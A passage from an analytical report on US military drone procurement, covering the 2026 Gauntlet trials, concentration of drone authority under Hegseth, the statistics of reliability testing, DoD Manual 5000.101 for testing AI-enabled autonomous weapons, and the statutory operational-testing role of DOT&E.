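| Gauntlet II | Fort Carson, August 2026 | 19 | Military operators | About 60,000 drones to be bought |

This time the department ranked the companies separately for long-distance attacks ("deep strike") and close-quarters battle. This addressed a weakness of the first round, in which officials admitted they were not always comparing similar drones, because a fixed-wing drone built for range will do badly inside a building. Perennial Autonomy came first in deep strike and Neros in close-quarters battle.

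The department bases the number of drones it buys from a company on the company's rank. Terrill (2026) reported in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* that Neros received an order for 14,000 drones and Perennial one for 8,000.

The next trial, Gauntlet 2.5, was for small reusable bombers that carry an 18-pound payload. Mukhina (2026), in *Seventeen makers head to Michigan to test bomber drones for the Pentagon*, reported that it was scheduled for October at Camp Grayling. Swarm Defense, one of the makers, built its prototypes in under three weeks, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. The third full Gauntlet should start in spring 2027 and the last that autumn.

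The programme kept a separate safety review for warheads despite the time it takes. In April 2026 it invited companies to submit designs for warheads that would fit several kinds of drone. The Drone Dominance Program's rules for that contest require a visible sign of whether the warhead is armed, a timer that keeps it safe until the drone has moved away from the launcher, and a way to end the mission or make the warhead harmless. A military board takes about 45 days to review each combination of drone and warhead. Companies could fly with training warheads in the June qualifier before the board finished its review, but they needed its approval for the August trial. The review should make a drone less likely to blow up the people launching it, but it does not assess whether the drone will go to the right target.

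### What the scores measure

Reliability gets the most attention in the Gauntlets because the score depends heavily on whether a drone completes its missions. The second round averaged about 81 sorties for each kind of drone, compared with roughly 31 in the first. Even if a fault never appeared in 81 flights, it could still occur on up to about 4 percent of flights, at 95 percent confidence. In an order of 14,000 drones, 4 percent is 560. The flights were also spread over different missions and conditions, so there is even less evidence about any one of them.

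The published categories do not include a separate score for predictability. The operators' ratings partly reflect it, since a drone that surprises its pilot will probably score poorly on usability. And a pilot who is steering the drone by video mostly knows what it will do next.

This becomes less true when software takes over part of the flight. Neros says its winning drone, the Archer AI, can fly itself to a target the operator has selected if communications fail. Under Directive 3000.09, it would then be a semi-autonomous weapon. Its operator has to trust the software to stay on the same vehicle when smoke drifts across the view or a similar vehicle passes in front. None of the publicly described categories measures how often the guidance switches to something else.

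A trial like this also leaves most questions of intent to the pilot. The organisers set the mission, the pilot finds the target, and the drone earns points for reaching it. The published descriptions do not mention decoys, or civilians whose presence should make a pilot call off the attack. The department could reasonably test the pilot's judgement in training instead if a person steers the drone all the way, but not if the drone chooses its own target. The companies do not always make clear in their publicity which kind of drone they are selling. Perennial said its drones had shown "precise, autonomous engagement" in the trial. Terrill's article does not say whether a person selected the targets, which the directive's classification depends on.

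### Quick replacement as a form of testing

Supporters of the Gauntlets argue that a cheap, expendable drone should be tested in use and then replaced with a better one. They say a design could easily be obsolete before a conventional test programme finished. Losing a $5,000 drone does little harm, and no order commits the department to one design for decades. Officials wrote on the programme's website that they "are not buying drones based on paper requirements".

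The strongest evidence for their view is the improvement between rounds. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 types tested at long range reached 15 kilometres. Selection must explain part of the increase, since the weaker entries had already failed the qualifier and the department flew fewer than half of the remaining types at long range, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

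Critics object that hitting targets on a range reveals little about how drones will perform when an enemy jams their signals. This was a serious gap in the first round. The department intended the second round to include GPS denial, communications jamming and electronic warfare, according to DroneXL (2026), and Perennial claimed that its systems had proved reliable "under heavily contested conditions". The objection is therefore weaker than it was in March 2026, but it still applies because trials test drones only against the jammers that the organisers bring.

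Misidentification is a harder problem for supporters of fast purchases, because replacing a drone does not undo a strike on a family car. Such errors are also hard to detect in the field. A unit will notice if its drones keep crashing on take-off, but if the video cuts out as a drone flies towards a target, the operator may never learn what it hit. The drone destroys itself in the strike, so it cannot be inspected afterwards.

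A drone can also change after the trial. The company can rewrite its guidance software while still filling the order, and may substitute components if parts run short. A drone delivered in December may therefore differ from the one soldiers flew in August. Another Gauntlet might catch a resulting fault, but only if the same model enters again, and by then troops may have had the changed version for months.

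The programme's officials called the first leaderboard "a snapshot of how the invited vendors performed", not a statement about the best drones in America. That seems right, but the limitation matters more because the size of the orders depends on the ranking.

### Who now chooses

DIU runs the Gauntlets, but Hegseth has been concentrating authority over drones. On 29 June 2026 he signed a Department of War memo creating a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to the deputy secretary. The manager oversees the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which inherited Replicator's work, and Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which handles defences against drones. The portfolio includes small drones, ground robots, most robotic boats, and software for autonomy and swarming, but excludes existing major programmes.

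For these systems, the manager decides when a design is ready for mass production, oversees operational tests, sets the standards for safety certification and can halt fielding as far as the law allows. The official who has to deliver drones quickly therefore also judges whether they are ready. Putting one official in charge can keep offices from blaming each other, and it can give the power to stop a weapon to someone able to use it. But the memo also declares that "speed of execution is paramount", which gives the manager little encouragement to do so.

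The memo does not mention the Pentagon's operational test director or the senior review required by Directive 3000.09, so it presumably leaves both in place. It sets up an executive board to advise the manager. Two of the board's members, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, are also among the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before fielding, so they may have to reject weapons from a programme they help run.

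Congress may find it harder to follow these programmes, and some members already had trouble getting details about Replicator. The manager leads all dealings with Congress about the programmes, and other parts of the department must coordinate with the manager before taking part. The manager can also decide what information to classify, if formally delegated that power.

The memo gave the manager 120 days from appointment to prepare a plan that includes criteria for moving designs into production. When the change became public, the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop whether it had named a manager, even an interim one. The Navy created a matching post on 5 August 2026.

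On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Most such commands use weapons that the services have bought, but Hegseth wants this one to have its own budget and authority to buy, so the same organisation could choose drones and prepare forces to fight with them. It is not clear how its powers would fit with those of the portfolio manager.

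Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) summarizes a report in The Intercept that former defense officials and contracting experts think the plan invites waste, fraud and abuse. Hegseth also started a 120-day study of future warfare, led by Elon Musk, the politician Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey. Luckey has an interest in the outcome because he founded Anduril, one of Replicator's suppliers, although the study does not itself award contracts.

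Owen West, who was DIU's director during the second Gauntlet, took leave to lead the team setting up the command. A memo he and his deputy issued on 30 November 2026, which Vincent obtained, lists the deadlines. The team was to send guidance to the forces and instruct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December. It has until 31 December to confer with Congress about the command's buying powers, and the Pentagon is due to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should be able to start work by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, but he would still need a law to create the command itself.

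## Testing for reliability and predictability

The Gauntlets ranked drones, which may be enough for choosing a supplier. To judge whether a weapon is reliable enough for combat, testers also have to estimate how often it will work and how uncertain that estimate is. The statistics for this are old and fairly simple. Measuring whether an operator can predict what a weapon will do is harder, and the Pentagon's manual on operational tests of autonomous systems dates only from December 2024.

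### How many successes are enough

Suppose a munition succeeds on a fraction R of its missions, and the result of one mission has no effect on the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then R multiplied by itself n times, or R^n. A poor weapon can get through a short test by luck, so testers choose enough trials to make such luck unlikely. To claim with confidence C that the true success rate is at least R, they need R^n to be no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives the length of a test in which nothing fails:

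n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up to a whole number

The last column below shows what the trials would cost if each one destroyed a $5,000 drone. The department planned to pay roughly that much per drone in the first Gauntlet.

| Success rate (R) | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence | Drones for the 90% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 22 | 29 | $110,000 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 59 | $225,000 |
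| 0.99 | 230 | 299 | $1.15 million |
| 0.999 | 2,302 | 2,995 | $11.5 million |

If a weapon succeeds in 20 trials in a row, testers can claim with 90 percent confidence only that its reliability is at least about 0.89. A weapon that fails one mission in nine would succeed in all 20 trials about one time in ten.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good weapons. A weapon that succeeds 99.5 percent of the time fails half as often as a requirement of 0.99 permits, yet it has only a 32 percent chance of completing 230 trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure instead, but they then need 388 trials to support the same claim.

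How high to set R depends on the kind of failure. An army might accept losing one munition in 20 to engine trouble, but it could hardly accept one in 20 hitting a farm truck. More serious failures have to be rarer, and it takes more trials to show that they are. To show with 90 percent confidence that fewer than one mission in a thousand ends in such a strike, testers would need 2,302 missions without one.

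### Why software strains the formula

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the missions the weapon will fly. Mechanical faults are often nearly independent, since a badly made fuse in one munition is usually weak evidence about the fuse in the next. But every munition carries the same software, so if a target-recognition program mistakes a snow-covered truck for a missile launcher, the whole stock will tend to make that mistake whenever it snows.

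Suppose it snows on 2 percent of the days when the munition will be used, and its software always fails in snow but otherwise works. Testers who fly 230 missions in the Nevada desert will record 230 successes. Over a year, the munition will work 98 percent of the time. But if a commander launches 50 of them on a snowy morning, all 50 will fail, and the commander could not have predicted this from the test results or the yearly average.

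The Air Force's Golden Horde trials show how much the strength of test evidence depends on whether the trials are independent. If all ten of the bombs dropped in 2021 worked, and each was an independent trial, they would support a success rate of about 0.79. But the bombs were dropped in two groups, and those in each group shared a plan, a radio network and the day's weather. If testers counted each group as a single trial, the figure would drop to about 0.32.

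Statisticians have a rough correction for trials that come in batches. If each batch has m trials and results within a batch have a correlation of ρ, n trials count as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 230 flights without a failure, flown ten a day with a correlation of 0.5 between flights on the same day, the divisor is 5.5. The flights therefore count as about 42 independent trials and support a success rate of roughly 0.95 instead of 0.99. Testers can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, so they have to judge it from what they know of the software.

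A test that mixes conditions shows only the weapon's average performance across that mixture. A commander who wants assurance of 0.99 reliability by day and by night, in each of clear air, rain and smoke, would need 230 trials without a failure in each of the six combinations, or 1,380 in all.

Testers also choose conditions deliberately to find combinations that break the software. In combinatorial testing, they select a small set of runs that together include every possible pairing of settings. Ten conditions with two settings each, such as day or night and jamming on or off, can combine in 1,024 ways, but six well-chosen runs cover every pairing. Six runs are too few to estimate how often the weapon fails with any precision, but they can reveal that it fails whenever jamming coincides with darkness, which 200 daylight flights would never show.

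### The images that developers may not see

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to run operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and lists combinatorial testing as one of the techniques. The manual applies to systems bought by any route. It was written mainly for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "launcher" or "truck".

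Programmes have to keep four sets of these examples.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Checks learning and helps developers adjust settings | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Measures the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Measures performance in realistic conditions | Testers only |

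Keeping the image sets separate matters because a model can do well on images it was trained on without having learned anything general. Validation images also become less useful as evidence, since developers keep adjusting the model until it scores well on them. Developers and testers share the ordinary test set so that both measure the model in the same way. But a company that knows what is in a test set can prepare for it, even unintentionally, so the manual forbids testers to share the independent set.

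That set must share no examples with the other three. It must reflect realistic operations, using existing scenarios such as the department's defense planning scenarios, and allow for false or faulty inputs. It must also include some examples unlike anything in the training data. For a launcher-hunting munition, these might be launchers under a new kind of camouflage net, or photographs taken through a scratched lens. The programme manager and the testers appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and look after the test data.

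Two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different examples, but they show almost the same scene. If one went into the training set and the other into the independent set, the programme would comply with the rule against shared examples but learn very little from the test. The manual partly addresses this by suggesting that testers measure how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the place where the weapon will fight. It does not specify how different the two sets have to be.

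The hidden set can also become less useful with reuse. If testers tell the developers which images the model got wrong, the developers will fix those errors, and a second test on the same images will make the new version look more accurate than it is. According to the manual, the independent set should grow over time, which would help if the new examples stay hidden.

### Scores that depend on what is in the test

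Test plans must include accuracy, precision and recall. For a model that identifies launchers, accuracy is the share of its judgements that are right. Recall is the share of launchers that it finds. Precision is the share of the objects it calls launchers that really are launchers, and it is the measure most closely related to the risk of hitting something else.

Suppose a model recognises 95 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of other vehicles. On a test set of 100 launchers and 100 other vehicles, it finds 95 launchers and makes one false identification, so its precision is 99 percent. In a district with 100 launchers and 10,000 other vehicles, it would again find 95 launchers, but it would also flag 100 cars, buses and tractors. Its accuracy there would be almost 99 percent, but its precision would be only 49 percent, so more than half of the objects it would attack would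 be the wrong ones.

The model is the same in both cases, and a programme office could honestly report either number. This is why the requirement for operationally representative data is so important.

### From the model to the whole weapon

A model that recognises launchers is only one part of a munition. The manual requires tests of the model inside the complete system, but says only that operational testing "may" include tests of the model by itself.

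When testers examine the model alone, they track its performance during training and look for bias, instability and vulnerability to deliberate deception. Because training involves chance, two runs on identical images can produce different models, so good results for one do not guarantee good results for the other.

Testers then install the model in the hardware and software it will use in combat. Developers often have to compress a model to fit it on a small computer, and the manual requires an evaluation of any effects. Testers run realistic missions with human operators, work out the consequences of an error, and record how the system responds to bad inputs. A model built to find launchers might pass every image test and still fail in the air because the camera vibrates or the picture reaches the computer half a second late.

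Complete systems can also behave in ways that nobody programmed. The Department of Defense calls this emergent behaviour when it arises from the interaction of simpler parts. For example, two munitions might search the same area, each with a rule to turn away if the other comes close. If both approached the only launcher there, they might repeatedly turn away and come back until their batteries ran down. Each would be following a sensible rule correctly, so a test of one munition alone could not reveal the problem.

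Directive 3000.09 requires an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and the manual directs test teams to document what they find. Neither specifies how long teams should keep looking for such behaviour. Testers can vary the number of munitions, the delays between them and the quality of their radio links, but a test with four munitions will not reveal behaviour that emerges only with 40.

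### Simulation and its approval

Testers can use simulation to run more trials. A computer can simulate 2,302 missions overnight, add a dust storm on demand and repeat crashes without destroying real munitions. The manual encourages testers to use simulation for rare or dangerous conditions and to combine it with live trials. In one such combination, a drone flies over a test range while its software receives radar signals from simulated enemies.

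A simulation has to go through verification, validation and accreditation before testers may use it as evidence. Verification checks whether programmers built the simulation as they intended. Validation checks whether it matches reality closely enough for a particular purpose. Accreditation is an official decision to accept it for that purpose. A simulator that reproduces a drone's turning circle to within a metre might be accredited for studying flight paths but still be useless for testing target recognition because its smoke looks unrealistic. For autonomous systems, the manual tells testers to concentrate on how faithfully the simulation represents the system's performance and surroundings.

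DOT&E said in its annual report for 2024 that live data must "validate and update" digital models. Live tests therefore remain necessary, but testers can use them to check the models' predictions. If a simulation predicts that a munition will lose its target at a certain density of smoke, testers can fly it a few times in real smoke. They learn more from those flights than from the same number in clear air, where everyone already expects the munition to succeed.

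Under the manual, developers do not see the independent test images, but developers and testers will use the same simulation environment throughout the system's life. A model developed in that environment may learn its peculiarities, such as shadows with sharper edges than real ones, and would then do well in the testers' simulation by relying on them. Real flights, or a second simulator built by somebody else, might expose this problem.

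### After the troops have it

A model that passed its tests can perform worse later even if its software stays the same. For example, if the enemy repaints its launchers or the season changes, the images reaching the munition can stop resembling those in the training set. Engineers call this data drift. The Department of Defense requires testers to make timely detection of drift possible and to support safeguards for fielded systems, such as automatic alerts and the ability to restore an earlier version of the software.

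Reasons to test a system again include drift, a deliberate update to the model, a new sensor or data source, and a change in the design or the threat. The programme manager must specify in advance which developments will trigger new tests. The manual gives no figure for how far performance may fall before new tests are required, which is understandable given the range of systems it covers, but a manager under pressure to deliver could set a lenient limit.

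Drift is especially hard to detect in a munition that destroys itself in the strike and may lose its video link before impact. To detect it, the unit using the munition would have to inspect the site with another drone, or regularly fly some munitions with the warhead disabled and recover them.

### Measuring what the operator expects

Most of these procedures test whether the system works, but the manual's requirements for human-machine integration also address predictability. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions across its full operating range, "including when the system exits the expected performance envelope" (the conditions it was designed for). They must also assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. Related measures cover how often the system performs unintended tasks and whether the instructions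 given to users are adequate.

The manual does not prescribe a method or a pass mark for any of these. One practical method would be for testers to have operators write down before each run what the munition will do, then compare their answers with what happens. By the same arithmetic, 20 correct predictions in a row would support only the claim that operators are right at least about 89 percent of the time.

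A simple count of correct predictions can mislead, however. Suppose a munition succeeds in 90 runs out of 100. One operator predicts success every time and is right 90 times, but foresees none of the ten failures. A second operator predicts failure before 15 runs and catches nine of the ten failures. With six false alarms and one missed failure, the second operator is right 93 times. The totals are close, but only the second operator could have held back most of the munitions that failed, so testers need to score predictions of failure separately.

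Testing whether an operator can predict a munition's behavior requires conditions in which it fails. When a test goes well, an operator who understands the munition and one who merely trusts it will give the same answers. Testers have to push it outside its normal conditions with jammers, decoys and smoke, and find out whether the operator can say where it will fail and what it will do next. The manual supports this by requiring test plans to identify surroundings that could push the munition beyond its expected limits.

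An operator's reaction time is easier to measure. If an operator takes eight seconds to realise that a munition has turned towards the wrong vehicle, and its dive lasts five seconds, the operator can't stop it in time even if the stop button works.

The manual also calls for testers to evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". Confidence is a doubtful goal in itself, because soldiers who trust a bad weapon may do more harm than those who distrust a good one and leave it unused. A better measure would compare operators' confidence with the weapon's record under the same conditions.

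### Learning by trial and error, and generative AI

Manual 5000.101 explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, earning points for good results. A program that flies drones might learn this way over millions of simulated dogfights. Generative AI produces text, images or plans, and a headquarters could use it to draft a list of targets and the order in which to strike them.

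Programs that learn by trial and error and programs that generate output such as battle plans do not fit neatly into the manual's four datasets. A program that learns by trial and error creates its own experience as it goes, so testers cannot simply hold back a quarter of the data, as they could with photographs. They would need scenarios, opponents or whole simulators that the program had never encountered. For a generated battle plan, testers have no single correct answer to use as a comparison. The Defense Department promised to update the manual when test procedures for these methods matured.

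It had not done so by the summer of 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list with entries up to 10 July 2026, still shows the December 2024 version, with no changes. Its companion list, *DoW Instructions*, which runs to 31 August, shows no changes to the general instruction on operational testing or the instruction on accrediting simulations.

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, but a service testing a munition trained by reinforcement learning has no binding rules on what data to withhold from training or what to measure.

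According to training slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, guidebooks give practitioners detail on how to meet the requirements that the department sets in instructions and manuals. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing of AI systems in general. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. This second volume covers autonomous systems that use machine learning or complex programmed rules, and includes a chapter on the challenges of systems that keep learning.

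The September guidebook is therefore probably the closest thing to guidance for a weapon trained by reinforcement learning. But it is only advice, written mainly for developmental testers, and it excludes decision aids that do not physically act. For example, it does not cover a generative program that recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer accepts every recommendation.

Other recent rules on generative AI have different aims. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) covers access to these tools across the service and their governance. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance effective 8 September 2026 sets procedures for writing software with AI. If the guidance speeds up programming, testers will have more new versions to examine.

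### One update and the tests it calls for

Directive 3000.09 describes software changes in terms of operating states, the conditions a system can be in at a given moment, such as searching or attacking. A state transition matrix records which states can lead to which others. After a software change, testers must recheck critical safety features and identify any new states. The operational test director can then order tests of each new or revised state. If the matrix has changed, the director may require new operational tests of the whole weapon.

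A loitering munition might have four states. It flies to its area (transit), looks for launchers (search), and either dives at one (attack) or comes down at a safe spot chosen before launch (ditch). In the original version, if the munition loses its radio link while searching, it ditches at once. Brief jamming therefore wastes many munitions, so the maker adds a fifth state, hold, in which the munition circles for up to five minutes without selecting any target. If the link returns, it resumes searching. If not, it ditches.

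| From | To search | To hold | To attack | To ditch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Search | n/a | New | Yes | Yes |
| Hold | New | n/a | No | New |
| Attack | No | No | n/a | Yes |

Testers would begin with automated checks of the old safety features. The warhead must stay safe near the launcher, and the operator's stop command must still work whenever there is a communications link.

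Testers would next examine the hold state. They would cut the link in strong wind, near the edge of the search area and with the battery almost flat, to see whether the munition stays where it should, selects no targets and ditches on time.

The three new entries in the matrix could justify another operational test of the whole weapon. When a munition resumes searching after four minutes, the launcher may have driven off and a fuel truck may have parked in its place. The crew has to know whether the software will start afresh or rely on earlier sensor data. If jamming lets the link return for a second every four minutes, each return could restart the five-minute clock, and the munition might circle until it crashed. A test that cut the link once and waited for the munition to ditch would miss this fault.

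The scheme works less well when the maker retrains the target-recognition model on new photographs, which is a very common kind of update. The munition may then choose different targets, but its states and the routes between them stay the same, so an official who looked only at the matrix would see no change. A strict tester could argue that the search state has been "revised". In any case, the directive's general requirements for testing and monitoring still apply, and under the manual, deliberate model updates are a reason to re-examine performance.

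It is also unclear how much of the old evidence still applies after an update. The 230 successful flights used the earlier version. Testers can count some of them toward the new version if engineers show that the change could not have affected the results, which is plausible for a new hold state but much less so for a retrained model.

Thorough testing can delay urgent updates. The Department of Defense also requires tests to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so that developers can respond to new threats. If the enemy starts using a new decoy, programmers might have a fix in three days, but testing it over 230 flights would take 23 days at ten flights a day. Automated tests and simulation can shorten the wait, but someone still has to decide how much uncertainty about the fix to accept, since the old version will keep attacking decoys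 until it is replaced.

### What testers lack

To run these tests properly, the government needs access to material that companies may regard as their property. Under the manual, programme managers must give the test team access to the developers' datasets, trained models and associated data rights. Operational testers should help write the contracts so that they can also obtain training methods and model settings. Without this material, testers can still fly the weapon, but they cannot check whether their test images resemble the training images or find out why the weapon chose the wrong vehicle if it does so.

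*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that contracts require companies to disclose how they designed a system and which parts use AI. Without that disclosure, according to the study, testers may face "hidden AI" that they do not know is there. This is most likely to matter when the department buys finished products quickly, because it has less opportunity to ask for access before ordering.

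Testers also need places and tools. DOT&E reported working with developers of autonomous vessels in 2024 to identify the test infrastructure they required, so the office had not yet settled what was needed at sea. CNAS wants the department to give testers and contractors common simulation tools that it has already validated, so that each programme does not build its own. This would save money and make results easier to compare. But an error in a shared simulator would affect every programme that used it, which is a good reason to keep some independent ones.

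The think tank also suggests adapting safety rules for tests, because no pilot dies when an unmanned aircraft crashes. Looser rules could allow more flights and more deliberate failures, which testers badly need. Tests can still endanger people, though. In 2025, a captain aboard a boat supporting an autonomous vessel went into the water off California.

Some requirements are too vague to test. The September 2025 guidebook lists incomplete, subjective or untestable requirements among the main difficulties, and warns that when software is opaque, its performance in untested scenarios is unknown. The operational testing manual requires testers to consider the department's five ethical principles for AI: whether a system is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. CNAS argues that engineers and policy officials need to turn such words into quantities that testers can measure.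 "Governable", for example, could be measured as the number of seconds between an operator's command to stop and the moment the munition breaks off.

Programmes do not always follow the existing guidelines closely. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by congressional auditors on military AI projects, including some for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

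The Department of Defense's September guidebook proposes several testing aids. With "cognitive instrumentation", engineers record what the software perceived and decided during a test, so they can tell whether a munition recognised its target or hit it by luck. Surrogate platforms let them try the software on a cheaper aircraft first. In an assurance case, the programme argues that the weapon is safe, giving evidence for each claim, which makes missing tests easier to spot.

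Runtime assurance adds a simpler program that monitors the complex one and takes over if the complex one is about to break a limit. This can help when there are too many situations to test, because engineers can analyse a small program far more thoroughly than a large neural network. A monitor can reliably stop a munition from leaving its search area, but it cannot correct a mistaken identification inside that area unless it has a better way of recognising targets.

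GAO reported in December 2025 that the department could test weapons faster by following leading companies more closely and testing repeatedly as a design develops. It made 13 recommendations. Frequent testing suits software that changes every few weeks and catches faults while they are still cheap to fix, but it requires enough people to plan each round and understand the results.

Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts from the operational test director's office in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO found that the cuts included officers who assess individual programmes. Some of the remaining officers now have more programmes to cover, or programmes in fields they do not know well. An officer without experience of machine learning could easily approve a test plan in which the supposedly independent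 test images came from the same flights as the training images.

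## Operational testing and the office that oversees it

Each service has its own agency for operational tests, in which ordinary troops use a weapon in realistic conditions. The agency answers to the head of the service, not to the office developing the weapon. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation works outside the services and reports independently to the defense secretary and Congress on the most important tests.

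Congress created the post in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed in tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to a letter to Hegseth about recent cuts there (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

### Full production has to wait for a test

Two sections of Title 10 of the U.S. Code define the director's powers. Under section 139, the president appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent and must tell both houses of Congress the reasons for removing one. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can take concerns directly to the secretary without anyone else's approval. The director can send observers to any operational test and see any department records that the job requires.

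Under Section 4171, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until its initial operational test is complete. The same rule covers large subprogrammes and parts of the missile defense system. Low-rate production is the first small batch, which gives testers factory-built weapons to try and lets the manufacturer set up its production line. This batch is often about 10 percent of the planned purchase, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

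The director must approve the test plan and its funding in writing before a major programme's test begins. Afterwards the director reports on whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is "effective and suitable for combat". The report goes to the secretary, two under secretaries and the congressional defense committees. The secretary may attach comments, but the committees must get the same text as the secretary. The department cannot make its final decision on full production until the committees have received the report.

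The U.S. Code also bars the manufacturer's employees from helping to conduct a major programme's test, except in jobs they would also do in combat. It does not accept an assessment based only on computer models, simulation or programme documents as the initial test, so troops still have to try the weapon itself.

For plan approval and reporting, a programme is "major" if it meets the legal definition, which depends largely on cost, or if the director designates it as major. The director can therefore apply these rules to a cheap autonomous munition. But the production rule is designed for a factory that makes a small batch and then waits. The order for 14,000 Neros drones after the second Gauntlet has no obvious low-rate phase, so the rule would probably do little to slow a purchase like this.

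### Effective and suitable

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets out the detailed requirements. It defines effectiveness as the degree to which a unit equipped with the weapon can carry out its missions, including against an enemy trying to stop it. Suitability is the degree to which the unit can keep the weapon working in the field, including its reliability, maintenance, transport, safety, training and how well people can operate it.

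A loitering munition that finds launchers well might be effective but unsuitable if a specialist has to adjust its seeker every morning. A munition that any soldier can unpack and launch in the rain might be suitable, but diving at inflatable decoys could make it ineffective.

The definition of suitability explicitly includes reliability. Neither it nor the definition of effectiveness includes predictability, although testers may come across it when they examine safety, training and the controls. Manual 5000.101 contains a separate instruction to assess predictability for autonomous systems. The commander's intent fits best under effectiveness, because testers judge effectiveness by missions rather than specifications.

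In the earlier example, a munition met its specification by destroying an abandoned launcher while the working ones survived. An operational test could expose this failure if helicopters then had to cross the valley, but it would probably record a success if the scenario ended with the munition's impact. The programme manager writes the scenarios with a team that includes testers and users, so the office responsible for delivering the weapon has some influence over how hard its test will be.

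Under the instruction, testers also evaluate collateral damage "as appropriate". Collateral damage is defined there as damage beyond the boundary of the intended target. That definition fits the excess damage from an oversized warhead better than it fits a strike on the wrong truck because the seeker selected it in error.

### When the verdict is bad or comes late

Section 4171 requires the department to complete the test and deliver the report, but it does not require a good result. The secretary can approve full production of a weapon that the director has found ineffective, and Congress can fund it. POGO cites the F-35 fighter, which went ahead despite reports of serious deficiencies.

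There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with the secretary, since a director with a veto could keep a flawed but useful weapon from troops who have nothing better. Commanders valued Predator, for example, even though it failed its test. But the report arrives late, when the factory is already running and the service has planned its budget around the weapon, so officials have strong reasons to continue.

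An autonomous weapon can also have flaws that are harder for a crew to work around than Predator's trouble with rain, such as a seeker that sometimes picks the wrong vehicle for reasons nobody understands.

The law also allows a weapon to be used before its test is finished. If the department decides to put a major programme into operational use, or to release procurement money for it, before deciding on full production, the director must send the report "as soon as practicable" afterwards, so Congress may learn of a weapon's faults after troops have used it in combat.

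### What each buying route requires

Instruction 5000.98 covers every buying route, but the tests differ. The table leaves out the routes for business software and for services.

| Route | Operational testing required | Who approves the plan | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major capability acquisition | Initial operational test before full production | The director for the largest programmes and others on the oversight list; otherwise the service | Service chief and programme manager; also the director, the secretary and Congress if listed |
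| Middle tier | Operational demonstration | The director if listed, before the programme enters the route; otherwise the service | As above |
| Urgent capability | Tests suited to the need before deployment, and an assessment afterwards | The director if listed; otherwise the service | As above |
| Software pathway | Initial operational test or a smaller assessment before a release | The director if listed; otherwise the service | As above |

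Under section 139, the service must also report all its operational test results to the director, even for programmes not on the list. But the director doesn't have to analyse those results or send Congress a separate report on each programme.

On paper, testers must still plan a middle-tier programme's demonstration as though it were a full initial operational test if troops will keep the weapon afterwards. The demonstration only has to support a preliminary judgement if the programme will move to another acquisition route.

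The fast routes differ more in later testing. Follow-on operational testing checks whether a weapon still works after an update or against a new threat. The instruction calls for more of it for AI-enabled systems, because they change quickly, but generally does not require it for urgent or middle-tier programmes. Managers of those programmes must still define what will trigger a new evaluation, and a programme that moves to another route can become subject to the requirement there. But a drone bought through the middle-tier route and kept by its unit could receive a retrained target-recognition model without a formal follow-on test.

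The rules for software are inconsistent. One passage requires an initial operational test for programmes on the software pathway and does not allow a smaller assessment to replace it. Another, which a programme short of time would presumably cite, lets the service's test agency choose between the two based on how critical the software is to the mission.

### How a programme gets onto the list

How closely people outside the service examine a test depends on whether the programme is on the oversight list. The largest programmes are on it automatically. The director may add a programme that could grow to that size, that Congress or the department takes a strong interest in, or that provides a critical military capability. Autonomy is not one of the criteria, so a small autonomous weapon gets onto the list only if the director considers it important enough.

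For a listed programme, testing cannot begin until the director has approved the overall strategy and the plan for the particular test. The programme must submit the final version at least 30 days before testing begins. Once testing has started, the director must agree to any change to the plan, although a test leader who cannot reach the director's representative in time may make the change and report it later. If testers lose required data, the test remains incomplete unless the director waives the requirement.

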